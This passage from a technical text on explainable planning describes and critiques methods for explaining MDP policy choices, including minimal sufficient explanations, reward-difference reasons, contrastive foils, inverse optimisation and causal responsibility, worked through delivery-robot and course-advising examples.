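Here $\delta(s', s_0)$ is 1 for the starting state and 0 otherwise, so it counts the initial visit. The sum adds visits reached through transitions, discounted by one step. The value of the policy is $V^\pi(s_0) = \sum_s \lambda^\pi_{s_0}(s)\, R(s, \pi(s))$.

An occupancy frequency can be greater than 1, because the planner may return to a state. One explanation for why the handwashing assistant does nothing is that this leads to a state without a prompt "about 12.71 times". The frequencies are discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step, so over the model's 100 steps they add up to just under 20, and the expected time without a prompt is nearly two thirds of that total. A carer who compared 12.71 with 100 instead might conclude that the assistant will talk most of the time.

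With one term for each state, the course-advising model would need 117.4 million terms. Khan and colleagues therefore group together all states that earn the same reward. They assume that the reward is a sum of reward variables, which play the part of reward components, and that each variable has only a few possible values. The value then needs one term for each value $r$ of each reward variable $R$:

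$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \sum_{R} \sum_{r} \lambda^{\pi}_{s_0}(R = r)\, r$$

The course-advising model has two reward variables, one for each degree requirement, and each has two values, so four terms are enough.

### Choosing the terms

An explanation that mentions only some of the terms still has to allow for the others. Khan and colleagues assume the worst about them. They count each omitted term as if every visit had earned the lowest reward that its variable can give, $r^{\min}$. The value of an explanation $E$ is therefore

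$$V_E = \sum_{i \in E} \lambda_i r_i + \sum_{j \notin E} \lambda_j r_j^{\min}$$

Without this assumption, an explanation could leave out a large penalty and appear to be worth more than the action itself. Khan, Poupart and Black, in *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies*, call the amount that a term adds to $V_E$ its gain, which is $\lambda_i (r_i - r_i^{\min})$. The procedure has five steps:

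1. For each value of each reward variable, find the states in which the planner earns it.
2. Compute how often the planner expects to be in those states, for the best action and for each alternative.
3. Compute the gain of each term for the best action.
4. Add terms in descending order of gain until $V_E$ exceeds the action value of every other action.
5. Put each chosen term into a sentence template.

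With all the terms included, $V_E$ equals the value of the best action, so the procedure always succeeds unless two actions are exactly tied.

For example, suppose that finishing a degree pays 100 points and covering three subject areas pays 20, while missing either requirement pays nothing. An adviser program recommends a pair of courses that has two possible rivals:

| Courses | Chance of finishing | Chance of covering three areas | Value |
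|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended pair | 0.86 | 0.90 | 86 + 18 = 104 |
| Rival A | 0.50 | 0.95 | 50 + 19 = 69 |
| Rival B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 80 + 10 = 90 |

The gains are 86 for finishing the degree, 18 for covering the areas and 0 for missing either one. If rival A is the only alternative, the explanation needs only the chance of finishing, since 86 is more than 69. The student is not told that rival A is slightly better for covering the areas. If rival B is the only alternative, 86 is less than 90, so the program adds the 18 for covering the areas, which brings the total to 104. If both rivals are available, the explanation also needs both terms, because it has to beat the better rival, B.

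Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, leaves the list unchanged. Khan and colleagues wanted this property so that a designer who sees a different explanation knows the model has really changed. Their proof relies on the frequencies adding up to the same number of steps for every action. If some actions end the task early, adding a constant to each step's reward can change both the explanation and the best action.

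The pseudo-code in *Policy Explanation and Model Refinement in Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Khan, 2013) contains two errors, so anyone implementing the method should work from the formulas. The loop ends when $V_E$ is below the runner-up's value, but it should end when $V_E$ is above it. The pseudo-code also subtracts a term's gain where it should subtract the term's worst-case value. In the example, this would give an explanation containing the first term a value of 0 instead of 86.

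### The three sentences

All three templates name the action and give the number of times it is likely to lead to a certain situation. The strongest adds that this number is higher (or lower) than for any other action. The program uses it only when the margin is large, which Khan and colleagues set at twice the next highest number. If the margin is smaller, the program uses the middle template, which says "as high as any other action". The weakest template makes no comparison and is for cases where another action does better on that term.

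In one example, the program's explanation was that taking courses CS343 and CS448 would lead to six completed courses by the final term "about 0.86 times, which is as high as any other action". The student would read the same words whether the best alternative had a 0.80 or a 0.50 chance of leading to that result, because 0.86 is less than twice 0.50.

The sentences also leave out the rewards. The program has checked that 86 is more than 69, but the student sees neither number, nor the 100 points for finishing used to calculate the 86. So the explanation is sufficient only for someone who already knows the reward function and the value of the next best choice. Printing "0.86 × 100 = 86, against 69 for the next best choice" would let the student check the argument.

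### How many terms were needed

Khan and colleagues computed explanations for 182 starting states of the course-advising model and 382 of the handwashing model, which has 19 terms. They also recorded how close the second-best action came, as a share of the best action's value:

| Terms needed | Course-advising states | Runner-up's share (mean) | Handwashing states | Runner-up's share (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
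| 1 | 134 | 0.46 | 0 | |
| 2 | 48 | 0.81 | 142 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0 | | 94 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 | | 119 | 0.68 |
| 5 | | | 2 | 0.61 |
| 6 | | | 25 | 0.69 |

Explanations were generally longer when the runner-up was close. The one exception, at five terms, is based on two states. But length is only a rough guide to how close a decision was. Among the course-advising states that needed a single term, the runner-up's share had a mean of 0.46 and a standard deviation of 0.41, so some of these decisions must have been much closer than others.

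The course-advising result of "at most two of four terms" is also weaker than it sounds, because the lowest reward of each variable always has a gain of zero. An explanation can therefore never need more than two terms, and the 48 longer explanations used both. The handwashing model is a better test because 16 of its 19 terms can have a positive gain. Its explanations used about three terms on average and never more than six.

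Computing the occupancy frequencies takes most of the time. In the worst case, this time grows with the cube of the number of states, but Khan and colleagues used a compact representation that merges states with identical values. On a laptop of the time, an explanation took about one second for course advising and four for handwashing, once the program had the optimal policy and the second-best action. Course advising was faster, despite having over 500 times as many states, because its reward function is simpler.

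### What students thought of the explanations

Khan and colleagues then showed the course-advising explanations to 37 computer science students at the University of Waterloo. Each student saw five recommendations, three with computed explanations and two with explanations written by human advisors. This gave 111 ratings of the computed explanations.

Students said they understood the explanation without further information in 59% of these ratings. In most of the rest, they wanted to see the frequencies for other actions or to know where the probabilities came from. They believed the explanation was accurate in 76% of the ratings, and in 71% they said it gave them extra information that helped them decide. The nine changes of mind among 26 initial disagreements come from the same ratings.

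These figures measure perception and persuasion. The study did not test prediction, which would have required asking students what the program would recommend next, for instance after a failed course. The accuracy ratings are especially hard to interpret because the probabilities came from the records of 14,000 undergraduates, which the participants could not check. A few participants asked how large the sample was. The study also did not compare short explanations with complete ones, so it cannot show that leaving terms out helped.

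The students preferred to have a human advisor as well as the program. When asked which explanations were most convincing, 57% of them chose both kinds together, 32% chose the advisors' alone and 11% chose the computed ones alone. About two thirds found the advisors' explanations easier to understand. The advisors thought the program could help them too, because its probabilities let them check their impressions of which courses were hard.

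Dodson, Mattei and Goldsmith, in *A Natural Language Argumentation Interface for Explanation Generation in Markov Decision Processes*, object that people reason badly with probabilities and that explanations for ordinary users shouldn't aim to cover enough of the reward. They built a course adviser at the University of Kentucky that picks the true statements most likely to convince the student. For each course a student might take next, it compares the value of that course if the student first takes the recommended course with its value if they first take each alternative. It then tells the student, in plain English, which later courses the recommendation prepares them for.

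Khan reports that users in a later study by the same group accepted these explanations more readily than his own, which is a good reason to use them if the aim is acceptance. But Dodson and colleagues call their output an argument, meant to convince the user that an action is good, and it comes with no guarantee that the reasons given are enough to make the action best. A designer looking for a fault in the model would want that guarantee.

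Many of the students instead wanted to know why the recommendation was better than their own choice, so Khan and colleagues also filled in the same templates for the students' preferred courses.

### Comparing only two actions

An explanation that shows an action is better than every alternative may need a different reason for each. The delivery robot's outside path is better than the hall because of collisions, and better than the offices because of privacy. Erwig and colleagues point out that such an explanation must include all of these reasons, whereas a person who asks about one alternative needs only the reasons that apply to it.

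The worst-case assumption lengthens the list further. The robot's trip can be divided into twelve one-minute steps, in each of which it may have a collision or enter a private room. On the outside path, its expected totals are 11.95 minutes without a collision and 12 minutes outside private rooms. If an explanation omits the second fact, the robot must be assumed to enter a private room every minute, which lowers the explanation's value by 60 points to −73, far below the hall's −14. The explanation therefore has to include privacy, even if the hall is the only alternative and is just as good for privacy. Yet it never includes the twelve minutes of travel that puzzled the person waiting for the parcel, because travelling earns the lowest reward of the time variable and so has a gain of zero.

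Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this by starting from the component-wise differences between two actions, $\Delta_c$, and using the values that the agent predicts for every component. They find the reasons for an action and the reasons against it in four steps:

1. Add up the size of all the negative differences. This is the total disadvantage $d$ of the chosen action.
2. Take the positive differences from the largest down until their sum exceeds $d$. These are the reasons for the action.
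3. Add up the reasons for the action again without the smallest of them, and call this sum $v$.
4. Take the negative differences from the largest in size down until their combined size exceeds $v$. These are the reasons against, and they show why the action needed all of the reasons for it.

Suppose the differences are +5, +4, +1, −6 and −2. The disadvantage is $d = 6 + 2 = 8$. The 5 alone does not exceed it, but 5 + 4 = 9 does, so the 5 and the 4 are the reasons for the action. Without the 4, the sum is $v = 5$. The 6 alone exceeds this, so it is the only reason against. The user sees three of the five differences, which are enough to show that the 6 would outweigh the 5 without the 4.

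The explanation for why the robot chose the outside path over the hall gives one reason for the choice, the difference in collisions (+7), and one against it, the difference in time (−6). It is as short as the earlier explanation but includes the extra travel time and leaves out privacy.

A program needs to handle two cases separately. If no difference is negative, the chosen action is at least as good on every component, and Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both lists empty, whereas the formula for the reasons in favour would return the largest advantage. If $v$ equals $d$, as with differences of +5, +3 and −5, no set of negative differences can exceed $v$, so the program should show all the negative differences.

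Erwig and colleagues tested an early form of this method, which gave only the reasons in favour of an action, on an agent that collected fruit on a grid while avoiding lightning. The reward had nine types, one for the lightning and eight for the fruit locations. In one position, the agent preferred moving right to moving up. The disadvantages of moving right totalled 0.20, and its three largest advantages, which totalled 0.22, were enough to outweigh them. Compared with moving left, moving right had disadvantages of about 0.12, which a single fruit's advantage of 0.14 outweighed. A single reward type was enough for the vast majority of action pairs.

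They also criticise Khan and colleagues for treating every state as a separate component, which would limit the method to small problems. This is fair for the basic form of the method, but grouping states by reward variable allowed it to handle 117.4 million states with four terms. Researchers still use the two-action version for trained agents. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024), for example, includes both lists among its measures of why an agent prefers one action to another.

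### What a short list hides

The two-action version shows reasons against an action, but it may show very few of them. If one advantage outweighs all the disadvantages, $v$ is 0 and the largest disadvantage alone exceeds it. For example, if the differences are +10, −3, −3 and −3, the user sees only +10 and one −3. Because the other two disadvantages are missing, the action appears to lead by 7 points when the real margin is 1.

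How the designer divides the reward also affects the explanation. If the three harms formed one component, the user would see +10 against −9 and recognise a close decision. By splitting a large harm into several small ones, a designer can remove most of it from the explanation without changing the reward function. Adding a bar for the sum of everything omitted would prevent this. In the example, that bar would show −6, and the bars would again add up to the true margin.

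Explanations made by the 2009 method leave out harms for a different reason. They never list the worst value of any reward variable, because its gain is always zero. This matters little when a variable has only two values, since a student who reads that the chance of finishing is 0.86 can work out the chance of not finishing. But one of the handwashing assistant's reward variables has 15 values, so a carer who reads how often two or three of the better ones occur cannot tell how often the worst one does.

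Even a complete proof that an action is best assumes that the model is correct. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations cannot justify the transition model or the reward function, only the action that follows from them. A short list of reasons can still help reveal an error in the model if it includes the reasons against the action. Suppose again that the designer typed a collision penalty of 2 instead of 20, so the robot drives through the crowded hall. Compared with the outside path, the hall is 6 points better on time and 0.7 points worse on collisions. A list of only the reasons in favour would mention just the time saved. If the list also includes the 0.7 points lost to collisions, someone who knows that the hall means 0.35 more expected collisions can work out that the robot is counting each one as only 2 points.

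## Answering why the planner did not do something else

A person who watches the delivery robot leave the building usually expected another route and wants to know why the robot did not take it. Researchers call the expected alternative the foil. A contrastive explanation gives the reason the planner chose its action rather than the foil. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic et al., 2021) shows why the foil matters with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. Asked why he robbed banks, Sutton replied that this was where the money was. His answer explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything at all.

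A reward difference chart also compares an action with a foil, but someone has to supply the foil, and the chart assumes that the planner returns to its optimal policy straight after the foil's first action. Four other procedures avoid one or both of these limits:

| Procedure | What it needs | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Replan with the foil as a constraint and compare the two plans | A foil that the planner's vocabulary can express, and time to plan again | The person has a particular alternative in mind |
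| Find policies that do better on one component and state what they lose on the others | A separate cost for each component | The person has no alternative in mind but wants to see the trade-offs |
| Find the reward weights that would make the foil optimal | Adjustable weights and a complete foil | The person doubts the weights, or wants to change them |
| Find the goals that no plan can achieve together | Goals that a plan either meets or does not | The person wants to know why they cannot have everything |

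### Forcing the foil

Krarup and colleagues began by collecting questions. They showed 15 people videos of plans in three settings whose rules the participants knew well, and recorded 168 questions. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and 151 fitted one of seven types. Each type corresponds to a constraint on the plan:

| Question | Times asked | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the plan include action A? | 75 | The plan must not contain A |
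| Why A in this state rather than B? | 35 | B replaces A, and the planner continues from there |
| Why does the plan not include A? | 17 | The plan must contain A |
| Why A before B rather than after it (or the reverse)? | 10 | The two actions must swap their order |
| Why A outside this time window? | 6 | A may happen only inside the window |
| Why A at this time rather than earlier or later? | 6 | A must happen earlier or later by at least a stated amount |
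| Why is A not in this time window? | 2 | A must happen inside the window and may also happen at other times |

The most common question, 45% of the total, was why the planner had included an action at all. In one of the researchers' own examples, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, move pallets between six shelves arranged in a ring. A robot has to set up a shelf before either robot can put a pallet there, and only one robot fits at each shelf. In the planner's 20-minute plan, Tom sets up two shelves and then drives from shelf 1 to shelf 2, where it has nothing to do. A user might well ask why Tom makes this trip.

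To answer, the program builds the constraint into the planning problem, which Krarup and colleagues call compilation:

1. Add a new fact, "Tom has not driven from shelf 1 to shelf 2", and make it true at the start.
2. Change the description of that drive so that it makes the fact false.
3. Add the fact to the goal.

Any plan that contains the drive now fails to reach the goal, so the planner has to find a plan without it. The planner's code stays the same. To explain why the planner left an action out, the program adds a fact that only that action can make true and makes that fact part of the goal.

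The new plan takes 23.5 minutes. Tom is standing at shelf 1, where the second pallet has to go, and Jerry cannot get past, so Tom has to fetch the pallet instead, which takes longer. In the original plan, the puzzling drive to shelf 2 got Tom out of the way. The program checks the new plan against the original problem and displays both plans side by side. The user can then ask about the new plan, and this question adds a second constraint to the first.

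Sometimes the answer is that no plan satisfies the constraint. Suppose the user asks why Tom sets up shelf 6 instead of loading the pallet waiting there. If Tom loads it, both robots are carrying pallets and neither destination is ready. A robot cannot set up a shelf while it carries a pallet, so neither robot can ever unload.

Krarup and colleagues wrote their compilations for planners whose actions have deterministic results, but the approach also helps with an MDP. When the hall was so crowded that the robot would have turned back at the door, the chart did not show the collisions that made the planner avoid the hall. If a constraint requires the robot to drive all the way through, the comparison includes those collisions, and the outside path is 6 points worse on time and 19 points better on collisions.

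A designer can impose such a constraint on an MDP by adding a yes-or-no fact to the state, which doubles the number of states. The designer also has to decide what the constraint means when outcomes are uncertain. If a door in the hall is sometimes locked, no policy can guarantee that the robot gets through, so the constraint might require only an attempt or a minimum probability of success.

Krarup and colleagues tested their system with 20 volunteers, who used it to understand the warehouse plan. Ten saw the two plans with the differences coloured and the costs highlighted, and the other ten saw the plans without either. Those with the highlighting asked more questions on average (5.1 against 3.7) and were more satisfied with the explanations. Their median response to favourable statements about the explanations was "somewhat agree", against "neutral" in the other group.

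Both groups could force foils, so the study tested the highlighting rather than the contrastive method itself. It also measured satisfaction rather than understanding. The published p-value of about 0.0000001 looks too small, since the reported t-value of 5.57 would give about 0.00003 with ten people in each group. The test probably treated each person's several ratings as if they came from different people.

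One participant wanted to see "the logic behind the reason that a specific action has been decided". A comparison of plans leaves much of that reasoning to the user, who has to notice that Tom is blocking the way. If the reward has components, showing how they differ between the two plans would at least let the user see which ones lower the foil's reward.

### Generating the foils

Someone who has never seen the building cannot suggest another route. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, therefore have the program find the foils. Their example is also a mobile robot that weighs travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas, and their method compares whole policies rather than single actions. For each component, the program does the following:

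1. Calculate the component's expected total under the planner's policy.
2. Set a target that is noticeably better.
3. Among the policies that meet the target, find the one with the lowest weighted cost on the other components. The component itself keeps only a small weight, enough to decide between policies that are otherwise equal.
4. State what this policy gains and what it loses.

The delivery robot's outside path takes 12 minutes. With a target of 8 minutes, the hall and the offices both qualify. The hall loses 8 points for collisions and the offices lose 10 points for privacy, so the program picks the hall. Using the template of Sukkerd and colleagues, the explanation would read roughly: "I could arrive 6 minutes sooner by going through the hall instead. However, this would increase the expected number of collisions by 0.35. I decided not to do that because the shorter time is not worth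 the extra collisions."

Only the route through the offices has fewer expected collisions than the outside path. It would reduce them by 0.05 and save 7 minutes, but take the robot into two private rooms. No route intrudes less on privacy than the outside path, so for privacy the program reports only that the robot already intrudes as little as possible.

These sentences do not state the weights, but a reader can work out limits on them. Since the robot takes 6 minutes longer to avoid 0.35 collisions, it must weight one collision at least as heavily as 6 ÷ 0.35 = 17.1 minutes of delay. In a user study, people who saw such explanations were better at judging whether the robot's plan suited a given set of priorities.

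The search in step 3 is a constrained optimisation. Its variables are how many times the robot is expected to take each action in each state, which are occupancy frequencies split by action. The expected total of every component is a weighted sum of these variables, so the target becomes one linear inequality. Further equations require the robot to leave each state, except the start and the destination, as often as it enters it.

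Without further constraints, the solution may be a policy that chooses actions at random. If the target were 9 minutes, the optimal solution would be to choose the hall or the outside path with equal probability, which averages 9 minutes and 0.225 collisions. Sukkerd and colleagues rule this out with on-off variables that allow only one action in each state. A fixed policy is easier to describe, and the robot makes the trip only once.

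The size of the required improvement also matters. If any improvement is enough, the program may present a route that takes 11.9 minutes, which shows little about the trade-off. If the target is too ambitious, it may be impossible to reach. Sukkerd and colleagues let the policy miss the target at a penalty, provided it still improves on the planner's policy. They leave open how to choose the target and the penalty, but suggest that the target could come from the user's question.

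Components such as intrusiveness have no standard unit, and an expected total of, say, 3.4 would mean nothing to most people, so the program reports how often each degree occurs. In one example, the robot is non-intrusive at five locations and somewhat intrusive at two.

Each component has at most one foil, so the route that puzzles a particular user may not appear. If the offices involved 0.06 expected collisions instead of none, they would no longer have fewer expected collisions than the outside path. The hall would still be the better choice for saving time, so the program would never mention the offices. A user who wondered about them would have to force the foil.

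### Finding the reward that would justify the foil

The user may accept all the predictions and still disagree with the weights. It then helps to know how much the weights would have to change for the foil to be best. If the collision penalty is $c$ and the other weights stay the same, the totals are $-6 - 0.4c$ for the hall, $-15$ for the offices and $-12 - 0.05c$ for the outside path. The outside path is better than the hall if $0.35c > 6$, so $c$ must be above about 17.1. It is better than the offices if $0.05c < 3$, so $c$ must be below 60.

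| Collision penalty | Hall | Offices | Outside path | Robot's route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | −15 | −12.5 | Hall |
| 20 | −14 | −15 | −13 | Outside path |
| 50 | −26 | −15 | −14.5 | Outside path |
| 70 | −34 | −15 | −15.5 | Offices |

The upper limit is less obvious. A designer who wants a safer robot might raise the collision penalty from 20 to 70. The robot would then drive through two private rooms on every trip to avoid an average of one collision in twenty trips, because the penalty for entering a room would be small compared with the penalty for a collision. Someone who looked only at the present plan, in which the robot enters no private rooms, would have no reason to expect a harsher collision penalty to make the robot more intrusive.

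The range also shows how much the decision depends on the exact penalty. Two people who would set it at 25 and 50 should both approve of the outside path. The designer's 20 is fairly close to the lower limit, since cutting it by 15% would send the robot through the hall. However, the range applies only to this situation. At night, when the hall has as few expected collisions as the outside path, the hall is better at any penalty.

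The other weights can be varied in the same way. This table shows what would make each foil the best route if only one weight changed:

| Foil | Collision penalty (now 20) | Cost of a minute (now 1) | Penalty for a room (now 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | Below 17.1 | Between 1.17 and 2 | No value works |
| Offices | Above 60 | Above 2 | Below 4 |

No value of the privacy penalty can make the hall the best route, because neither the hall nor the outside path goes through a private room. A user who suspects that the robot avoids the hall because of the privacy penalty can therefore rule that out.

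For a planner with many states, listing every policy would take too long, but there is a shortcut. Let $n_k^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected amount of component $k$ (minutes, collisions or rooms) after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$, and let $w_k$ be its cost per unit. The policy is optimal in every state exactly when no single departure from it lowers the cost:

$$\sum_k w_k \big[n_k^\pi(s,a) - n_k^\pi(s,\pi(s))\big] \geq 0 \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

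Since $\pi$ is fixed, the amounts $n_k^\pi$ do not depend on the weights. The program evaluates the policy once for each component, as in reward decomposition, which leaves linear inequalities in the weights. If $\pi$ is the planner's policy, these inequalities give the range of weights over which the planner's behaviour stays the same. If $\pi$ is the foil, they give the weights that would justify it, so the foil has to be a complete policy and not just a first action.

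Inverse optimisation finds the smallest change to a problem that makes a given solution optimal. In *Explaining Path Plan Optimality*, Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni use it to explain routes on the maps used for navigation in robotics and computer games, which are made of polygons labelled by terrain. In their main examples, each metre of easy ground adds a penalty of 1 to a path, and each metre of hard ground, such as stairs, adds 8. The user draws the path they expected, and the program finds the fewest polygons that must be relabelled to give that path the lowest total penalty. On a map of a university campus in Barcelona, one answer was that two staircases, 14 polygons in all, would have to be easy ground.

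The faster method starts by comparing the foil with only the planner's path, rather than with every possible path. It finds the smallest change to the map that makes the foil at least as good as the planner's path, then replans on the changed map. If a third path is now better than the foil, the program adds it to the list of paths that the foil has to match and repeats the search.

The delivery robot example shows why the repetition is necessary. Suppose a user asks why the robot did not go through the offices, and the program may change only the penalty per minute. For the offices to match the outside path, the penalty has to be 1.29. At that penalty, however, the hall totals −15.7 and the offices −16.4, so the robot would go through the hall. After adding the hall to the list, the program finds that the penalty has to be 2.

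Several changes may be equally small. For the offices, lowering the room penalty by 1 works as well as raising the penalty per minute by 1. The smallest total change alters both weights. With penalties of 1.17 per minute and 4.58 per room, all three routes total −15, so the offices tie for best. However, a person would probably find a change to one weight easier to use. Which change is smallest also depends on the units, since measuring time in seconds would divide the penalty per unit of time by 60. Brandão and colleagues avoid this problem by counting changed polygons, and they can list all the equally small changes by excluding each one as they find it.

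Brandão and colleagues keep the costs per metre fixed and change the map, so their explanations concern the facts rather than the objective. The equivalent answer for the robot is that the hall would be best if it had fewer than 0.35 expected collisions. Someone deciding whether to clear the hall needs this answer, while someone setting the collision penalty needs the figure of 17.1. In the Brandão user study, explanations based on map changes satisfied people more and improved their understanding of the map more than explanations that compared the paths' costs.

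No weights can justify some foils. A route that takes longer than the outside path and has more collisions is worse however time and collisions are weighted. Less obviously, a reasonable compromise can also fail. Suppose a covered walkway takes 9 minutes and has 0.3 expected collisions. It is faster than the outside path and safer than the hall. But those two routes average 9 minutes and 0.225 collisions, which is better than the walkway at any positive collision penalty, so at least one of them must also be better. A user who wants this compromise cannot get it by adjusting the weights and would need a limit on travel time instead. The method of Sukkerd and colleagues can still present the walkway as a foil, because it searches with a target rather than new weights.

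### Showing which goals conflict

People often object that the planner should have delivered quickly, avoided private rooms and had hardly any collisions, all at once. One could force the planner to meet each of these demands in turn, but each new plan would show only one way of meeting the demand. *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* (Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues, 2020) instead describes what all possible plans have in common. It deals with oversubscription planning, in which the planner has more goals than it can achieve. If a user asks why the plan does not achieve certain goals, the answer lists the other goals that the planner could not achieve if it achieved those.

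To apply this to the delivery robot, someone has to turn the components into goals that a route either meets or does not:

| Route | Arrives within 8 minutes | Enters no private room | At most 0.1 expected collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | Yes | Yes | No |
| Offices | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside path | No | Yes | Yes |

The robot can meet any two of the goals, but no route meets all three. If the person asks why the parcel will take more than 8 minutes, the answer is that every route that takes 8 minutes or less either enters a private room or has more than 0.1 expected collisions. This is true whatever the reward weights are, so a person who distrusts the weights can accept it. But because the answer does not depend on the weights, it does not explain why the robot sacrificed speed rather than privacy.

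The underlying relation is entailment, where one plan property entails another if every plan that has the first also has the second. Here, arriving within 8 minutes entails giving up at least one of the other two goals. Proving this requires searching through all plans, not just finding one, and the number of goal combinations doubles with each added goal, so 20 goals have over a million combinations. In *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*, Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues introduced faster algorithms that handle many states at once and skip parts of the search, and extended the method to more complex properties.

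The thresholds need as much thought as reward weights do. If the person could wait 13 minutes, the outside path would meet all three goals and the conflict would disappear. Letting people change their requirements and ask again is therefore useful. Eifler, Brandao and colleagues built a web platform for this kind of repeated planning, described in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, and used it for a user study. The method is most useful to a designer before anyone has set the weights, because it shows which conflicts no choice of weights can remove and which ones the weights decide.

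### Finding what was responsible

The planner can reject a foil because of the reward, the state or the transition model. Suppose the robot sets off at midday. The question "why not the hall?" then has three correct answers: each collision loses 20 points, it is midday, and the expected number of collisions in the hall at midday is 0.4. Each is correct because a large enough change to it would send the robot through the hall.

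Most methods for explaining MDPs look at only one of these parts. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) puts all of them into one framework. The framework represents the calculation of the optimal policy as a structural causal model, a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. Its algorithm, MeanRESP, looks for the variables whose present values cause the action. The user can restrict the search to the reward, for example, or to features of the state, and the program puts the causes it finds into sentence templates.

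Sometimes a variable matters only in combination with another. Suppose the collision penalty could reasonably be as low as 18, and the expected collisions in the hall as low as 0.38. Neither change alone alters the route. With both, the hall totals −12.84 and the outside path −12.9, so the robot takes the hall. Under one common measure, a variable's responsibility is $1/(1+m)$, where $m$ is the smallest number of other variables that must change with it. Here $m$ is 1 for both the penalty and the expected collisions, so each would have a responsibility of one half.

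The result depends on which changes the analyst allows. If the analyst allows a penalty of 10, the penalty is fully responsible, because that change is enough by itself. An analyst who considers only small changes to the penalty but lets the crowd vary as much as it does over a day will conclude that the crowd was responsible. Anyone who reports a cause in this way should also report the alternatives they considered.

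Exact causal analysis is often too slow for a large MDP, so Nashed and colleagues also developed approximate versions and studied their errors. In one user study, participants significantly preferred the causal explanations to those of existing methods. A second study used a self-driving car to examine whether people's preferences depend on how much control they have over the vehicle. Preference does not show that participants could identify the cause correctly, but it is relevant to choosing among types of cause, because that choice depends partly on what people find useful. A person waiting for a parcel can use the explanation "it is midday", but an auditor needs to know the penalty.

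In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) use "responsibility" in a simpler sense, to mean the difference an action makes to the expected total. At one junction on their example map, going east leaves an expected distance of 5.667 squares and going south leaves 9.667, a difference of 4. The explanation is that the robot moves east "because it leads to the shortest route". They also tried explaining that an action keeps more options open, and limiting the explanation to critical states, where the choice of action matters most.

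One hundred people on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk rated seven kinds of explanation for routes on three maps. Adding either reason, the shortest route or flexibility, to a plain statement of the action raised participants' ratings of their own understanding. Mentioning the shortest route also raised their trust that the explanation was correct, but mentioning flexibility hardly did. Explaining only the critical states saved time but lowered the ratings for understanding, and participants preferred a list of every move to this shorter version by 58% to 26%.

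Chen and colleagues write in their analysis that explanations combining all three features did not increase understanding as they had expected, but in their summary they claim an increase. The study is therefore poor support for the combined form. The ratings for the simple reason are also weaker evidence than they seem. On a map where the robot minimises distance, every move it makes leads to the shortest route, just as every action of an optimal planner has the highest expected reward. The simple reason identifies the objective but includes neither the 5.667 nor the 9.667. People evidently feel that they understand more when they receive a reason, even one that would fit any move.

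### Vague foils, ties and better foils

The question "Why did the robot go outside?" does not contain a foil. The person may have expected the hall, the offices, another robot or a delivery in the evening, and each of these needs a different answer. If there are few plausible foils, the program can answer for all of them or ask which one the person means. Alsheeb and Brandão (2023) answer questions with partly specified foils on road networks, such as why the fastest route does not pass through a certain place. Many routes pass through that place, so Alsheeb and Brandão combine inverse optimisation with methods that generate a variety of short routes. Their answers refer to factors such as road closures, speed limits and congestion.

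A precise foil may still leave the person's purpose unclear. Krarup and colleagues consider a user who asks why Tom does not set up shelf 4, which the warehouse plan does not need. When they force this action, Tom sets up the shelf, then carries on as before without using it, and the plan takes 23 minutes instead of 20. They then require the action to contribute to a goal. In the new 29-minute plan, Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4, picks it up again and takes it to its destination. Setting up the shelf now formally contributes to a goal, but it is still pointless. Asking what the user hoped to gain from shelf 4 would probably help more than adding a third constraint.

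If the foil is exactly as good as the plan, the reward contains no reason for the choice. For example, if the hall took 5 minutes instead of 6, it would total −13, the same as the outside path. The sentence template of Sukkerd and colleagues would then produce the false statement that saving 7 minutes is not worth 0.35 extra collisions, when the two balance exactly. A program should check for ties and say that either route would do. Near-ties call for similar caution because the estimates may be off. With the hall at 6 minutes, the outside path is better only if the hall has more than 0.35 expected collisions, and an estimate of 0.4 from a few dozen trips could easily be wrong by more than 0.05.

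The foil can be better than the plan. Many planners stop at a good plan because finding the best one would take too long. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 random constraints for problems from planning competitions and gave the planner the same time for the constrained problems as for the originals. On the harder problems, many of the constrained plans were better than the originals. The largest improvement shortened a plan of about 256 time units by 85. Although a constraint adds no new plans, it can steer the search away from an unpromising region. The correct answer to "why not B?" is then that the planner failed to find it, and the user should probably take the new plan.

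The opposite error, making the suggestion look worse than it is, is harder to notice. For 86 of the 840 problems, the planner ran out of time without finding a plan or proving that none existed, so a reader who concluded that the suggestion was impossible could be wrong. The planner may also find a poor version of the foil. This is especially likely when one action replaces another partway through, because the planner keeps all the earlier steps, which it chose to prepare for the original action. Only an optimal planner, or a proven limit on how good any plan with the foil could be, can show that the foil is worse. Without either, a program can accurately report only that it found nothing better in the time it had.

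## Correcting the user's beliefs about the planner's model

Someone who expected the delivery robot to take the hall may be wrong about the planner's reward, transition model, state or goal. The person's beliefs about these make up their mental model, which model reconciliation corrects until the plan looks optimal in it. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* and compared earlier explanations, which drew only on the planner's own model, to a soliloquy.

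### Complete explanations

The method needs the planner's model $M^R$, the user's model $M^H$ and a plan $\pi^*$ that is optimal in $M^R$ but usually not in $M^H$. Let $D$ be the set of single differences between the models, such as the penalty for a collision or the time that the hall takes. Correcting a difference replaces the user's value with the planner's. If $M_E$ is the user's model after the corrections in a set $E \subseteq D$, then $E$ is a complete explanation when

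$$V(\pi^*, M_E) = \max_{\pi} V(\pi, M_E)$$

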